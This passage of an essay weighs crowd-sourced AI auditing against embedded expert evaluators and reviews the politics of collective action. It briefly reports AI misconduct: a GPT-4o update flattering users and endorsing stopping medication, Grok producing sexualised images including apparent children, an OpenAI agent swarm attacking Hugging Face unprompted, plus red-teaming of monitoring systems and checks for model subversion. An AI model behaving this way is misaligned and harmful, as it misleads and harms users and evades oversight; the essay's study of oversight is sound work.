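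The follow-up, *Does This Button Work?* (2022), relied less on volunteers' opinions. Mozilla randomly assigned different feedback buttons to 22,722 people and compared what YouTube recommended afterwards. The most effective button, which asks YouTube not to recommend a channel, prevented 43 percent of unwanted recommendations, while the "Not interested" button prevented 11 percent. A few researchers designed the experiment, and the public supplied more data than any test team could have produced alone. YouTube objected that Mozilla had misunderstood what the buttons were for, and Mozilla had no power to make YouTube change them.

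AI developers cooperated from the start with the public testing event at the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2023. More than 2,000 people tried to provoke failures in chatbots from companies including Meta, Google and OpenAI. Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that helped organise the event, counted over 17,000 conversations and judged that about 15 percent of them succeeded in provoking a failure. Participants had 50 minutes each and chose from a list of challenges, so the event was better for measuring how often known kinds of failure occur than for finding new ones. The companies could decide which failures to fix.

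In April 2025, users noticed within days that an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, had made it absurdly flattering. They posted examples of it praising terrible business ideas and approving of people's decisions to stop taking medication. OpenAI released the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April. The company's *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) says that the automated tests had looked good and that a trial with a small number of users had gone well. Some of its expert testers had thought the model's behaviour seemed slightly off, but the company released the update anyway.

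This is good evidence that a crowd can catch what a developer's formal tests miss, but weaker evidence that experts can't see such problems, because some experts had seen this one. Users may also have helped cause the problem, since OpenAI had begun training the model partly on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to like flattery. No outside body had to measure the flattery or force OpenAI to act, because the company had its own reasons to avoid an embarrassing product.

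xAI, the company behind Grok, gave in to pressure less readily. At the end of December 2025, users of the social network X began asking the chatbot to turn photographs of women, and sometimes of children, into sexualised images, and Grok posted the results publicly. Women who found such images of themselves were among the first to complain. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. X first restricted the feature to paying customers. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation on 12 January 2026. Two days later, X said that it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes.

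That flaw was on public display, so discovering it did not take thousands of testers. The complaints mattered because they quickly alerted governments, which could threaten X with more than embarrassment. The estimate was possible only because the images were public, since a campaign group could not have sampled pictures that people made in private.

### Turning complaints into evidence

A screenshot shows a developer that something went wrong once. To fix the problem, the developer usually needs to reproduce it, which is hard when the system can answer the same question differently each time. If a model gives a dangerous answer in one attempt out of 20, a developer who tries five times has a 77 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong. A useful report therefore includes the model version, what the user asked, and how many attempts failed.

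A shared format makes it harder to leave such things out. On WeAudit's form, users describe what they observed, why it could be harmful and to whom, and what a better output would look like. The form includes the last question mainly because the answer often makes the complaint clearer. The students filed 164 reports, and 84 people recruited online checked whether the reports were clear and whether they could understand why the reporter saw harm. Ten professionals who evaluate AI systems in industry then reviewed the results and said they could imagine using them. Their response is encouraging, but it doesn't show that companies would fix problems because of a report. The professionals whom Park and colleagues interviewed also wanted to know which areas testers had covered and whether a failure still occurred after a fix.

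Even unverified complaints can help an overseer decide where to look. Raji and colleagues cite research in which complaints about American nursing homes predicted the homes' next inspection results. They recommend a national system for reporting incidents with algorithms, like those for medicines and aviation. But they warn that people in poor and minority neighbourhoods complain less about bad streets, and may also complain less about bad software. An agency that relied only on complaints would neglect these people, so it would have to seek out their reports.

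A flaw report also has to reach everyone who can act on it. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a standard report for flaws in general-purpose AI and calls on developers to run programmes for receiving such reports. It also proposes a centre to coordinate disclosure across developers, because a flaw in one company's model often affects other companies' models. Software security has worked roughly this way for decades.

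Researchers who do this work run legal risks. Raji and colleagues report that Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter to New York University researchers who were studying its advertising, and that the German group AlgorithmWatch faced legal threats over its study of Instagram. AI developers' terms of use can forbid much of what a tester needs to do, and a company that sees someone provoking harmful outputs may suspend the account without asking why. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Longpre and colleagues, asks developers to promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow rules for responsible disclosure, and not to suspend their accounts. A developer could withdraw both promises, so a statute would protect researchers better.

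### When the reports pile up

All these measures would bring in more reports, and critics object that the reports would soon overwhelm the people who sort them. If an agency received 100,000 reports a month and spent ten minutes on each, it would need about 111 people working 150 hours a month, which is more than NIST employs on all its AI work. Poor reports can also divert attention from real dangers. Raji and colleagues describe a scheme of restaurant hygiene notices that led inspectors to spend their time on disputes over the notices' accuracy instead of on dangerous kitchens. AI has also made it easier to write plausible nonsense. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used software project curl, wrote in *Death by a Thousand Slops* (2025) that only about 5 percent of that year's security reports had identified real vulnerabilities.

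Supporters of distributed auditing reply that most reports repeat one another. If software could group the 100,000 reports into 5,000 distinct complaints, six people could read them all at the same pace. A standard form would help with the grouping, and volunteers could check each other's reports before an official saw them, as the recruits did for WeAudit. This seems right for common problems, but it works less well for rare ones, which are the main reason for having so many testers. When one speaker of a minority language reports a flaw that nobody else has reported, the report looks much like a mistake, and a system that ranks complaints by how many people make them will put it at the bottom. Someone also has to read a fair sample of the single reports, and that person needs the skill to tell which describe real flaws and which are misunderstandings.

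## The case for a small number of well-equipped overseers

Many of the failures that AI experts fear most would never appear in those reports, because nobody outside the company could notice them. This is the technical argument for relying on a few skilled overseers with inside access. A separate, political argument is that mass campaigns do harm. Many campaigners accept only the first argument. They want experts inside the companies and see public pressure as the way to get them there.

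### What the public cannot test

Casper, Ezell and colleagues made the technical argument early, in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). An auditor with white-box access can calculate which change to an input would push a model towards a forbidden answer, instead of guessing. The auditor can also retrain the model slightly to see whether an ability the developer suppressed comes back. Casper and colleagues add that training data, documentation and the results of internal tests help an auditor decide what to test.

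Even a very large group of people is unlikely to find a rare failure by guessing. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a prompt contains one particular sequence of four words, each drawn from 10,000 common words. There are 10^16 such sequences. If 100 million users each tried 1,000 at random, the chance that any of them would find the right one is about one in 100,000. An auditor with white-box access may not find it either, because a search guided by the model's internals can get stuck, but the auditor can at least tell whether the search is getting closer.

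Some of the evidence overseers need lies outside the finished model. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, agreed in November 2026 to examine four claims at OpenAI. The newsletter writer thezvi lists them in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*: training did not reward models for subverting their developers, strong tests do not provoke subversion, models have not attempted it during internal use, and OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. An outsider with an ordinary account could begin to check the claim about tests. Checking the other three requires access to training data, internal logs and monitoring systems that customers don't see.

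A few people with such access can apparently accomplish a lot. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, later did the same at OpenAI, with a similar result. These are METR's own summaries, but they describe about nine person-weeks of work on systems to which the public has no access.

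However, insiders also miss some failures. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviews 58 documents on audits of how AI systems interact with other software and their surroundings, and argues that audits of the model alone miss failures that arise from the combination. If a hospital's scheduling software misreads a correct answer from a model, the hospital's staff will notice before an evaluator at the developer's office does. The technical argument is therefore strongest for training and internal use, and much weaker once customers build on the model.

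### Embedded evaluators

Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, called in June 2026 for mandatory testing by outside experts, with a government agency able to block dangerous models, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that developers should slow down enough for safety work to catch up, a step that did not require a new law. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and that over the summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone asking them to.

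Amodei proposed that, as a first step, every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators continuing, "employee-like access". The team would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. In later steps, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. He considers the evaluators essential to verifying any promise to slow down, including the pledges that campaigners might win.

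Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its competitors. It already published hundreds of pages about its models' risks, but Amodei admitted that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Brittney Ball (2026) found that admission more telling than the page count. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company would adopt the same kind of access, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

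Amodei had said that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control", but as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over publication, according to two people Reuters interviewed for *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* in The Indian Express. The companies feared that evaluators would leak trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. Evaluators had meanwhile published a letter, signed by more than 200 researchers, that set out their minimum conditions, including control of their findings and protection from retaliation.

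On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff had company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of its own risk teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes but can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Other evaluators have less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

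Six people is a small team, given that Stein and colleagues allowed up to twelve for a single threat. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier developer, because they would spend most of their time keeping up with its internal documents.

OpenAI's version, which it signed on 16 November, is narrower. Apollo has six people there for four months. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Transluce is spending six weeks on the quality of the company's alignment tests, and Goodfire is analysing models' internals during training. None of the four is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which was the main purpose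 of embedded evaluators in Amodei's plan.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that nobody has access to OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the groups seem able to talk to employees. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The relationships may deepen, but the current access falls far short of what Altman promised in September.

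### Why mass campaigns might backfire

A march needs a demand short enough to fit on a placard, such as "Pause AI". "Give qualified evaluators access to training logs, subject to narrow redactions" is too long. Part of the political argument against mass campaigns is that they may get a slogan adopted instead of a policy that would work.

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) that a pause would also slow safety researchers, who learn by trying their methods on advanced models. Development would move to countries that hadn't paused and might be less careful. Chips would keep improving during the pause, so developers could make a sudden leap when it ended instead of the small steps that give everyone time to react.

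Amodei also thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He now thinks there is plenty to study and that an extra year or two would be valuable, which weakens Belrose's point about learning. Her points about other countries and sudden leaps still stand. Amodei (2026) still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. But these are objections to a pause, and most of them would not apply to a campaign for evaluators' access.

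Critics also worry that public campaigns could make AI oversight partisan and lose overseers the goodwill they rely on. If one party adopts a campaign's cause, the other gains a reason to oppose it, and officials who used to take experts' advice may start to see them as partisans. Evaluators who work inside a company at its invitation have even more to lose, because a company under attack from campaigners may decide that outsiders are a liability. This polarisation hasn't obviously happened yet. Steve Bannon and Susan Rice both signed the Future of Life Institute's statement, though signing a petition is much less politically risky than voting in Congress.

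Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, expects public attention itself to hurt the experts' cause, according to Transformer's *A deal not worth making* (October 2025). He thinks that as more voters care about AI, their worries about children and jobs will draw attention away from the risks of frontier models, while the industry's super PACs make politicians harder to win over. Leicht and another policy writer, Dean Ball, therefore urged safety advocates to leave their broad coalition and settle early, accepting preemption of many state AI laws in exchange for federal rules on frontier AI.

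Shakeel Hashim, who wrote the Transformer article, agrees that other concerns will probably overshadow frontier safety. He draws the opposite conclusion, that safety advocates will then need their allies more than ever, and that abandoning them would make future coalitions harder to build. He would trade only preemption of state rules on frontier safety. Hashim's argument seems stronger unless the early deal would settle the matter permanently, and laws on a fast-moving technology rarely do.

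The events of 2026 don't fit Leicht's forecast very well either. After the attack on Hugging Face, the public paid attention to catastrophic risk, which he had expected to lose out. The companies' pledges on evaluators came after that alarm, so public attention at least didn't prevent them. Observers disagree about how much it helped. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* attributes OpenAI's agreements to political pressure, and notes that OpenAI linked them to the voluntary pact it had signed at the White House. thezvi writes that no one was forcing the company to do anything. Both can be right, because a company may find it embarrassing to ignore a pact it signed, even if nobody can enforce it.

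### Whether the overseers stay independent

An expert with full access to a company is of little use if the company can influence what the expert reports. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) define regulatory capture as a policy outcome that harms the public interest and results from industry influence. They interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy and listed 15 ways companies exert such influence. Fifteen of the experts mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies steer which problems officials discuss and how they measure them. Thirteen mentioned lobbying and other direct advocacy, ten mentioned influence over academics, and nine mentioned companies' control over what officials learn. These are experts' opinions, and they don't establish how often influence has changed a policy.

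The list includes influence over private bodies that do a regulator's work, such as auditors. Embedded evaluators are an obvious case, since Anthropic and OpenAI choose who examines them. thezvi relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and remarks that Goodfire's work there looks a lot like contracting. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* mentions that developers had given METR computing credits as well as access. Because developers pay so well, some evaluators may later work for the companies they examine.

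The risk of losing access can influence even an evaluator that cares only about public safety. Suppose such an evaluator has one damaging finding and expects to make three more of equal importance if it keeps its access. If it thinks a blunt report carries a 40 percent risk of ending that access, publishing bluntly gains one finding but loses an average of 1.2 future findings (40 percent of three), so the evaluator does better by softening the report.

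Evaluators already face something like this pressure. After investigating the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI, METR and Redwood edited their report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to the company's comments. They stood by their conclusions and said that nothing else important to them was missing. But they also said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after future incidents had influenced how they drafted and redacted the report, The Indian Express reports. They deserve credit for disclosing this, and it is hard to see how anyone in their position could have ignored that risk.

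Fixed terms would reduce the fear of losing access. If a company could not end an evaluation for two years, the 40 percent risk in the example would fall to zero until renewal. But someone other than the company would have to decide on renewal. OpenAI's assessments have fixed terms of six weeks or four months, but an assessor who wants another one still has to keep a good relationship with OpenAI.

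Rotating staff regularly, as regulators do with the examiners they place inside large banks, would also make it harder for evaluators to become too friendly with the people they examine. Wei and colleagues name no remedy for that kind of influence and call for more research. But frequent rotation leaves less time for evaluation. A newcomer who needs three weeks to learn a developer's systems would spend half of a six-week assignment doing so, but only about 3 percent of a two-year one.

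METR has fairly strong publication rights at Anthropic, although readers of a redacted report still have to take somebody's word for what is missing. Apollo's rights at OpenAI are weaker where it matters most, because it can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal. An employee who knows that managers overruled a safety objection may well keep quiet, especially since OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers who had worked closely with METR on the Hugging Face report. METR has asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, which would make such conversations safer.

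Public funding would break the financial tie. Stein and colleagues recommend funding audits with a mix of public money and industry fees, and suggest appointing auditors from a pool according to their expertise. The trial with environmental auditors supports this. But public money doesn't guarantee access. The British government funds AISI, yet the Trump administration blocked American companies from giving it their models for early testing and lifted the block only in the autumn of 2026, according to TVN24's *Apel w sprawie AI. Pionierzy chcą nowego organu*.

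## Whether large numbers beat concentrated money in politics

Only legislators can give evaluators a legal right of access and public money that no company controls, and the AI companies lobby those legislators too. Economists and political scientists have argued since the 1960s about whether many people with a little at stake can beat a few rich organisations with a lot at stake. Most of their evidence comes from contests over tariffs, taxes, copyright and internet rules. The public has won some of these, mostly when it was trying to stop something.

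### Why small groups organise more easily

Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, argued that people with a common interest often fail to act on it. A farmer who would gain from a tariff gets the higher price whether or not he pays dues to the organisation lobbying for the tariff, and his dues alone almost certainly won't decide whether it passes. If he cares only about his own income, he will keep his money and hope that other farmers pay, which economists call free riding.

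Free riding gets worse as a group grows. In an encyclopedia article, *collective action* (2008), Olson compares a group of ten, whose members each get a tenth of the benefit of anything they do for the group, with a group of a million, whose members each get a millionth. If $100 of lobbying would raise a group's expected gains by $5,000, a member who paid the $100 would get back $500 in the group of ten but only half a cent in the group of a million.

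Olson thought large groups could organise if they had selective incentives, which are rewards or penalties that depend on whether a person contributes. Some unions made membership a condition of employment, and American farm organisations deducted dues from the rebates farmers received from cooperatives. Consumers and taxpayers have no similar incentives. Olson noted that no major country has an organisation that works mainly for consumers and counts most of them as members.

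AI oversight fits his description well. There are only a few frontier developers, and a strict law could cost each of them billions of dollars, so each has good reason to hire lobbyists even if its competitors benefit too. The law might make hundreds of millions of people a little safer, but hardly any would gain enough to justify spending an afternoon campaigning for it.

People contribute more than Olson's theory predicts. *The Logic of Collective Action Revisited* reports laboratory experiments in which groups of up to 100 people could provide a shared benefit as well as small groups did, even though one person's contribution to a large group made almost no difference. But the researchers had already assembled these people and asked them to decide whether to contribute, which is most of what a campaign has to do.

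### When more people means more influence

In *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, Esteban and Ray (2001) accept that each member of a larger group does less. They ask whether the group's total effort also falls, since a million small efforts may add up to more than ten large ones.

In their model, groups compete for a prize, and a group's chance of winning is its share of the total effort. Consider two groups, and suppose that every member of the winning group enjoys the prize in full, as everyone enjoys cleaner air. Each member keeps adding effort until the benefit of a little more equals its cost:

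$$\frac{(1-p)\,w}{A}=\text{cost of one more unit of effort}$$

Here p is the group's chance of winning, w is what winning is worth to one member, and A is the total effort of both groups. Esteban and Ray assume the prize is the same for all groups, but the condition also holds when it differs between them.

Olson's result takes an extreme form if every unit of effort costs the same, because the ratio of two groups' total efforts then equals the ratio of their members' individual stakes. Suppose a proposed law would cost 10 firms $1 billion each and would be worth $1,000 to each of a million citizens. A citizen has a millionth as much at stake as a firm, so the citizens' chance of winning is about one in a million. Ten million citizens would have no better chance, because each would do less.

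Now suppose that each member's cost is half the square of their effort, so that every extra unit costs more than the last. The ratio of efforts becomes the square root of the ratio of total stakes, where N is the number of members:

$$\frac{p_{\text{citizens}}}{p_{\text{firms}}}=\sqrt{\frac{N_{\text{citizens}}\;w_{\text{citizens}}}{N_{\text{firms}}\;w_{\text{firms}}}}$$

The million citizens have $1 billion at stake in total, and the firms have $10 billion. The square root of one tenth is about 0.32, which gives the citizens a 24 percent chance. With ten million citizens, both sides have equal total stakes and equal chances.

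| Number of citizens | Their chance if effort has a constant unit cost | Their chance if each extra unit costs more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | about one in a million | 24% |
| 10 million | about one in a million | 50% |
| 100 million | about one in a million | 76% |

The citizens do so much better in the last column mainly because each additional unit of effort costs the firms more. In the 24 percent case, each firm's last unit costs it about $4,300. If the firms could buy as much effort as they liked at $100 a unit, while the citizens' costs rose as before, the citizens' chance would fall to about 2 percent. Esteban and Ray expect something like this in practice, because a volunteer has only 24 hours in a day, while a rich group can often pay someone else to do the work. Still, lobbyists who know the right people are scarce, so even a rich company probably can't buy unlimited influence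 at a constant price.

The second cost assumption also makes the citizens' first small efforts almost free. In the 24 percent case, the firms spend about $91 million in total, while the million citizens contribute effort that costs them about $91, or about a hundredth of a cent each. Real people can't make an effort that small. Writing an email takes several minutes, and someone with so little reason to write one won't start. An organiser can help a great deal by making the first step smaller, such as by putting a legislator's phone number on a website that people already have open.

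The model also assumes all effort counts equally, whoever makes it. ControlAI's campaign in Britain suggests otherwise, since winning a legislator's signature took either at least a thousand emails or only about two briefings. And the citizens have to know they have something at stake, which is easier with a tax than with monitoring an AI company's internal systems.

### What happened on 98 American policy issues

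Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009), in *Lobbying and Policy Change*, tested the power of money on a random sample of the issues Washington lobbyists work on. They picked organisations from official lobbying reports, giving the most active ones a greater chance, and asked a lobbyist at each which issue they had dealt with most recently. This produced 98 issues, from trade with China to fees for social workers in nursing homes. The researchers interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002 and followed each issue for about four years.

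They grouped everyone who wanted the same outcome into a side, and compared the resources of the sides on each issue. The side with more of a resource won about half the time:

| Resource | Share of issues won by the side with more of it | Number of issues |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying expenditure | 52% | 64 |
| Campaign contributions | 47% | 64 |
| Business finances | 48% | 37 |
| Members | 53% | 64 |
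| Allies in the middle ranks of government | 56% | 55 |

None of these figures differs from an even split by more than chance could explain. Baumgartner and colleagues write that if money bought influence, the split should be 80/20 or at least 60/40. Their data rule out 80/20. But with 64 issues, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points, so the 52 percent for lobbying expenditure is compatible with a true figure of 60. Gilens and Page point out in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014) that when Baumgartner and colleagues took several factors into account at once, they found a modest tendency for the richer side to win.

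One reason for the weak results is that rich and poor groups often work together. Drug companies and AIDS activists, who usually fight over prices, jointly lobbied Congress to pay for medicines for people without adequate insurance. Each company contributed $5,000 and each activist group $500, and Congress funded the medicines. When a rich group and a poor group win together, their difference in wealth can't explain the result. A strong lobbying campaign on one side also tends to provoke one on the other.

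These results don't show much advantage for large numbers either. The side with more members won only 53 percent of the time, and the number of organisations on a side had no significant effect. Defending existing policy helped most. After four years, policy had stayed the same on about six issues in ten. Baumgartner and colleagues add that existing policy is partly the result of earlier lobbying, so money may already have shaped it before their study began.

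Existing US policy on AI oversight relies on the companies' consent. This puts anyone who wants stricter oversight at a disadvantage, because the companies can often win just by keeping that policy in place.

### Whose opinions policy follows

Gilens and Page took 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favoured a particular change in federal policy, and checked whether each change happened within four years. For each question, they estimated the views of people with a median income and of people richer than 90 percent of the population. They also counted how many powerful interest groups supported or opposed the change.

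The preferences of average citizens, affluent citizens and interest groups each seemed to predict policy when taken separately. When Gilens and Page put all three into one statistical model, the effect of average citizens almost vanished. A policy change had about a 30 percent chance of adoption whether few or most average citizens supported it. The chance rose from 18 to 45 percent if support among the affluent rose from one in five to four in five. Interest groups mattered about as much, with a 16 percent chance of adoption when five groups were strongly opposed and none were in favour, and a 47 percent chance when interest groups were strongly favourable.

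Average and affluent Americans mostly want the same things (the correlation was 0.78 after adjustment for survey error), which makes it hard to work out whose opinion influenced policy. This makes newspaper reports that America was an oligarchy harder to support. Bashir (2015), in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, applied Gilens and Page's method to artificial data in which average citizens had about half as much influence as the affluent. In more than a fifth of the trials, the method wrongly showed average citizens having essentially no influence.

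Bashir also found that average citizens got their way on 47 percent of the 185 questions where the two groups disagreed. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found much the same in *When do the Rich Win?*. According to a summary by the Institute for Free Speech, a group that opposes limits on political spending, the rich and the middle class agreed about 90 percent of the time, and the rich won 53 percent of the disagreements. Enns adds in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* that even where the two groups support a policy to different degrees, policy ends up about where it would if politicians represented only the middle class.

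The critics have seriously weakened the claim that ordinary people have no influence, but they haven't shown that ordinary people have as much influence as the rich. A side can win half its disagreements by luck or because it happens to prefer existing policy, and average citizens preferred existing policy more often in these disagreements.

Both sides in this debate measure what people tell pollsters. Very few of those people had marched, written to anyone or changed their vote over the issue. So a weak effect of opinion doesn't mean campaigns are useless, and the large majorities who support AI oversight in polls don't by themselves put much pressure on Congress.

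### Why business wins when few people are watching

*Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), by the political scientist Pepper Culpepper, offers an explanation of when public opinion starts to matter. Culpepper studied the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. In a hostile takeover, someone buys control of a company against the wishes of its managers, who may then lose their jobs. Managers care intensely about these rules, which most voters have never thought about. In all four countries, managers largely got the rules they wanted.

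Money was only part of the reason. Takeover law is technical, so politicians and journalists relied on managers' expertise, and governments often let committees with strong business representation draft the rules. A politician who overruled the managers would have annoyed powerful people and gained no votes. Culpepper argues that this changes when voters pay more attention to an issue, as they did with executive pay. Parties then compete to side with voters, and technical knowledge counts for less.

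Among the 98 issues that Baumgartner and colleagues studied, the correlation between salience and policy change was only 0.11 after four years. Their findings don't necessarily contradict Culpepper, because they measured whether policy changed, while he was explaining who got what they wanted. Greater attention could help the public to block a change as well as to obtain one, and Culpepper would count both as wins for the public. A weakness of his evidence is that it comes from a small number of cases that he chose himself.

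Much of AI oversight resembles takeover law in that the rules matter a great deal to companies, but almost nobody else will ever read about them. Examples include how many days an evaluator has before a release and what a company may redact from a report.

### The defeat of SOPA and PIPA

Obscure technical bills do sometimes become famous. In 2011, film studios, record companies and the US Chamber of Commerce backed two bills against foreign websites that distributed pirated films and music, the Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA) in the House and the PROTECT IP Act (PIPA) in the Senate. The bills would have let the government get court orders requiring search engines to remove links to these sites and payment companies to stop dealing with them. Early versions also required internet providers to block the sites. PIPA passed its Senate committee unanimously.

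Opponents, including technology blogs and digital-rights groups, had argued for months that the bills would break parts of the internet's address system and make ordinary websites responsible for policing their users. On 18 January 2012, the English Wikipedia shut down for a day and showed visitors a page about the bills. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, said that 162 million people saw the page and that eight million used it to look up how to contact their representatives. Google put a black bar over its logo and collected about seven million signatures against the bills.

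According to a count by the investigative news organisation ProPublica, the number of declared supporters in Congress fell from 80 to 65 in a day, while the number of declared opponents rose from 31 to 101. Two days after the blackout, those leading the effort in each chamber postponed the bills, which never came to a vote.

This case illustrates Culpepper's mechanism. Many members had supported the bills because they sounded harmless and the film industry wanted them. Once millions of people were paying attention, voting for the bills could hurt a member politically. The campaign also got people to make the first small effort, because Wikipedia users who wanted to look something up had a reason to read the page and could act on it in a few clicks.

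The bills' defeat was hardly a victory of people over money, though, because the public had rich allies who also owned the websites where it spent its time. Google spent nearly $10 million on federal lobbying in 2011, on this and other subjects, and Facebook, eBay and Yahoo also opposed the bills. The White House had criticised the bills four days before the blackout, and their sponsors were already backing away from blocking websites. Public pressure probably turned a delay and a compromise into a complete defeat.

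AI campaigners can't count on the same help. Google and Meta, Facebook's parent company, are now among the companies they want to oversee, so Google is unlikely to put a petition for stricter AI laws on its home page.

### The European Parliament's rejection of ACTA

A European campaign won soon afterwards with much less help from big companies. It opposed the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA), a treaty on enforcing patents, trademarks and copyright that the European Union had negotiated with the United States, Japan and others. The EU and 22 of its member states signed the treaty in January 2012. Business groups, the European Commission and most national governments supported it.

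Protests started in Poland that month and spread in February to cities across Europe, where tens of thousands of people marched in freezing weather. They feared that internet providers would have to spy on customers, although the final text was milder than the leaked drafts. About 2.8 million people signed a petition against the treaty. Poland suspended ratification and Germany put off signing. On 4 July, the European Parliament rejected ACTA by 478 votes to 39, with 165 abstentions.

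In *Public Opinion and Interest Group Influence* (2014), Andreas Dür and Gemma Mateo conclude that citizen groups beat better-funded business groups by drawing public attention to a treaty that few people had heard of and turning opinion against it. Members of the Parliament then had to worry about their voters. Business groups had expected easy ratification and did little to win over the public until it was too late.

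The Parliament also had its own reasons to reject the treaty. Its members had complained for years about the secrecy of the negotiations. They had only recently gained the power to reject trade agreements and had never used it, and the protests gave them a popular occasion to do so. They also couldn't amend the treaty, so the Commission couldn't save it by meeting some of the protesters' demands.

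### Net neutrality and the fake comments

The American fight over net neutrality shows what can happen when a campaign has to win repeatedly. Net neutrality is the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike and not, for example, slow down a video service that refuses to pay them. In 2014, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed rules that would have allowed some paid fast lanes. The comedian John Oliver urged his viewers to object, and the FCC received about 3.7 million comments, most of them in favour of net neutrality. In February 2015, the FCC adopted much stricter rules by three votes to two.

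The comments weren't the only cause. Netflix and other large websites also wanted strict rules, and President Obama publicly asked for them in November 2014. Obama's role fits Baumgartner and colleagues' conclusion that presidents and other officials are especially important when policy does change.

After the 2016 election, the FCC's new Republican majority proposed to repeal the rules. This time, the FCC received more than 22 million comments. In 2021, the New York Attorney General reported that nearly 18 million of them were fake. A campaign funded by internet providers had spent $4.2 million to generate more than 8.5 million of the fakes. It had hired marketing firms to recruit supporters with offers such as gift cards, and most of these firms had made up people's consent. The Attorney General found no evidence that the providers knew about the fraud, though the people running the campaign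 had ignored warning signs.

There were also about 9.3 million fake comments in support of net neutrality. One 19-year-old student submitted 7.7 million of them using software and invented names. The real opposition to repeal was strong. Ryan Singel of Stanford University examined the roughly 800,000 comments that were not form letters or duplicates and found that 99.7 percent opposed repeal. The FCC repealed the rules anyway in December 2017.

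The commissioners could do this because nobody elects them. The law requires an agency to consider the arguments in comments, but the agency does not have to count the comments as votes. The fake comments also gave officials an excuse to ignore the real ones. In 2017, one student with a script sent millions of similar comments, and a language model could now make every comment different. Legislators and agencies therefore have less reason to be impressed by a large number of messages. A thousand people who turn up in person, or whose addresses an official can check, may influence them more.

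The Senate voted to restore the net neutrality rules in 2018 and the House did so in 2019, but neither chamber took up the other's measure. California passed its own net neutrality law in 2018, and it survived a court challenge. The FCC restored the federal rules in April 2024 under a Democratic majority, but a federal appeals court struck them down in January 2025.

### Why a veto is easier to win than lasting supervision

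In all three cases, people were defending the internet as they already used it, and campaigners could reach them through it at almost no cost. The demand was simple, and people could time it to an expected vote in Congress or the European Parliament, or to a deadline for comments. Elected legislators gave way quickly, while the FCC listened only when its majority already leaned that way.

These cases are famous successes, whereas most public campaigns fail and get little attention. The cases are therefore better evidence of how public campaigns can succeed than of their success rate.

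Stopping SOPA took one large effort, and nobody had to monitor the film studios for compliance afterward. The studios could try again, but they would have to start over and persuade legislators who remembered the phone calls.

A rule that regulates an industry needs defending for as long as the industry dislikes it. If a company tries to weaken the rule once a year and campaigners have an 80 percent chance of winning each time, they have only an 11 percent chance of winning ten times in a row. Existing law has an advantage, so 95 percent may be more realistic, but even then the chance of keeping the rule intact for ten years is only about 60 percent.

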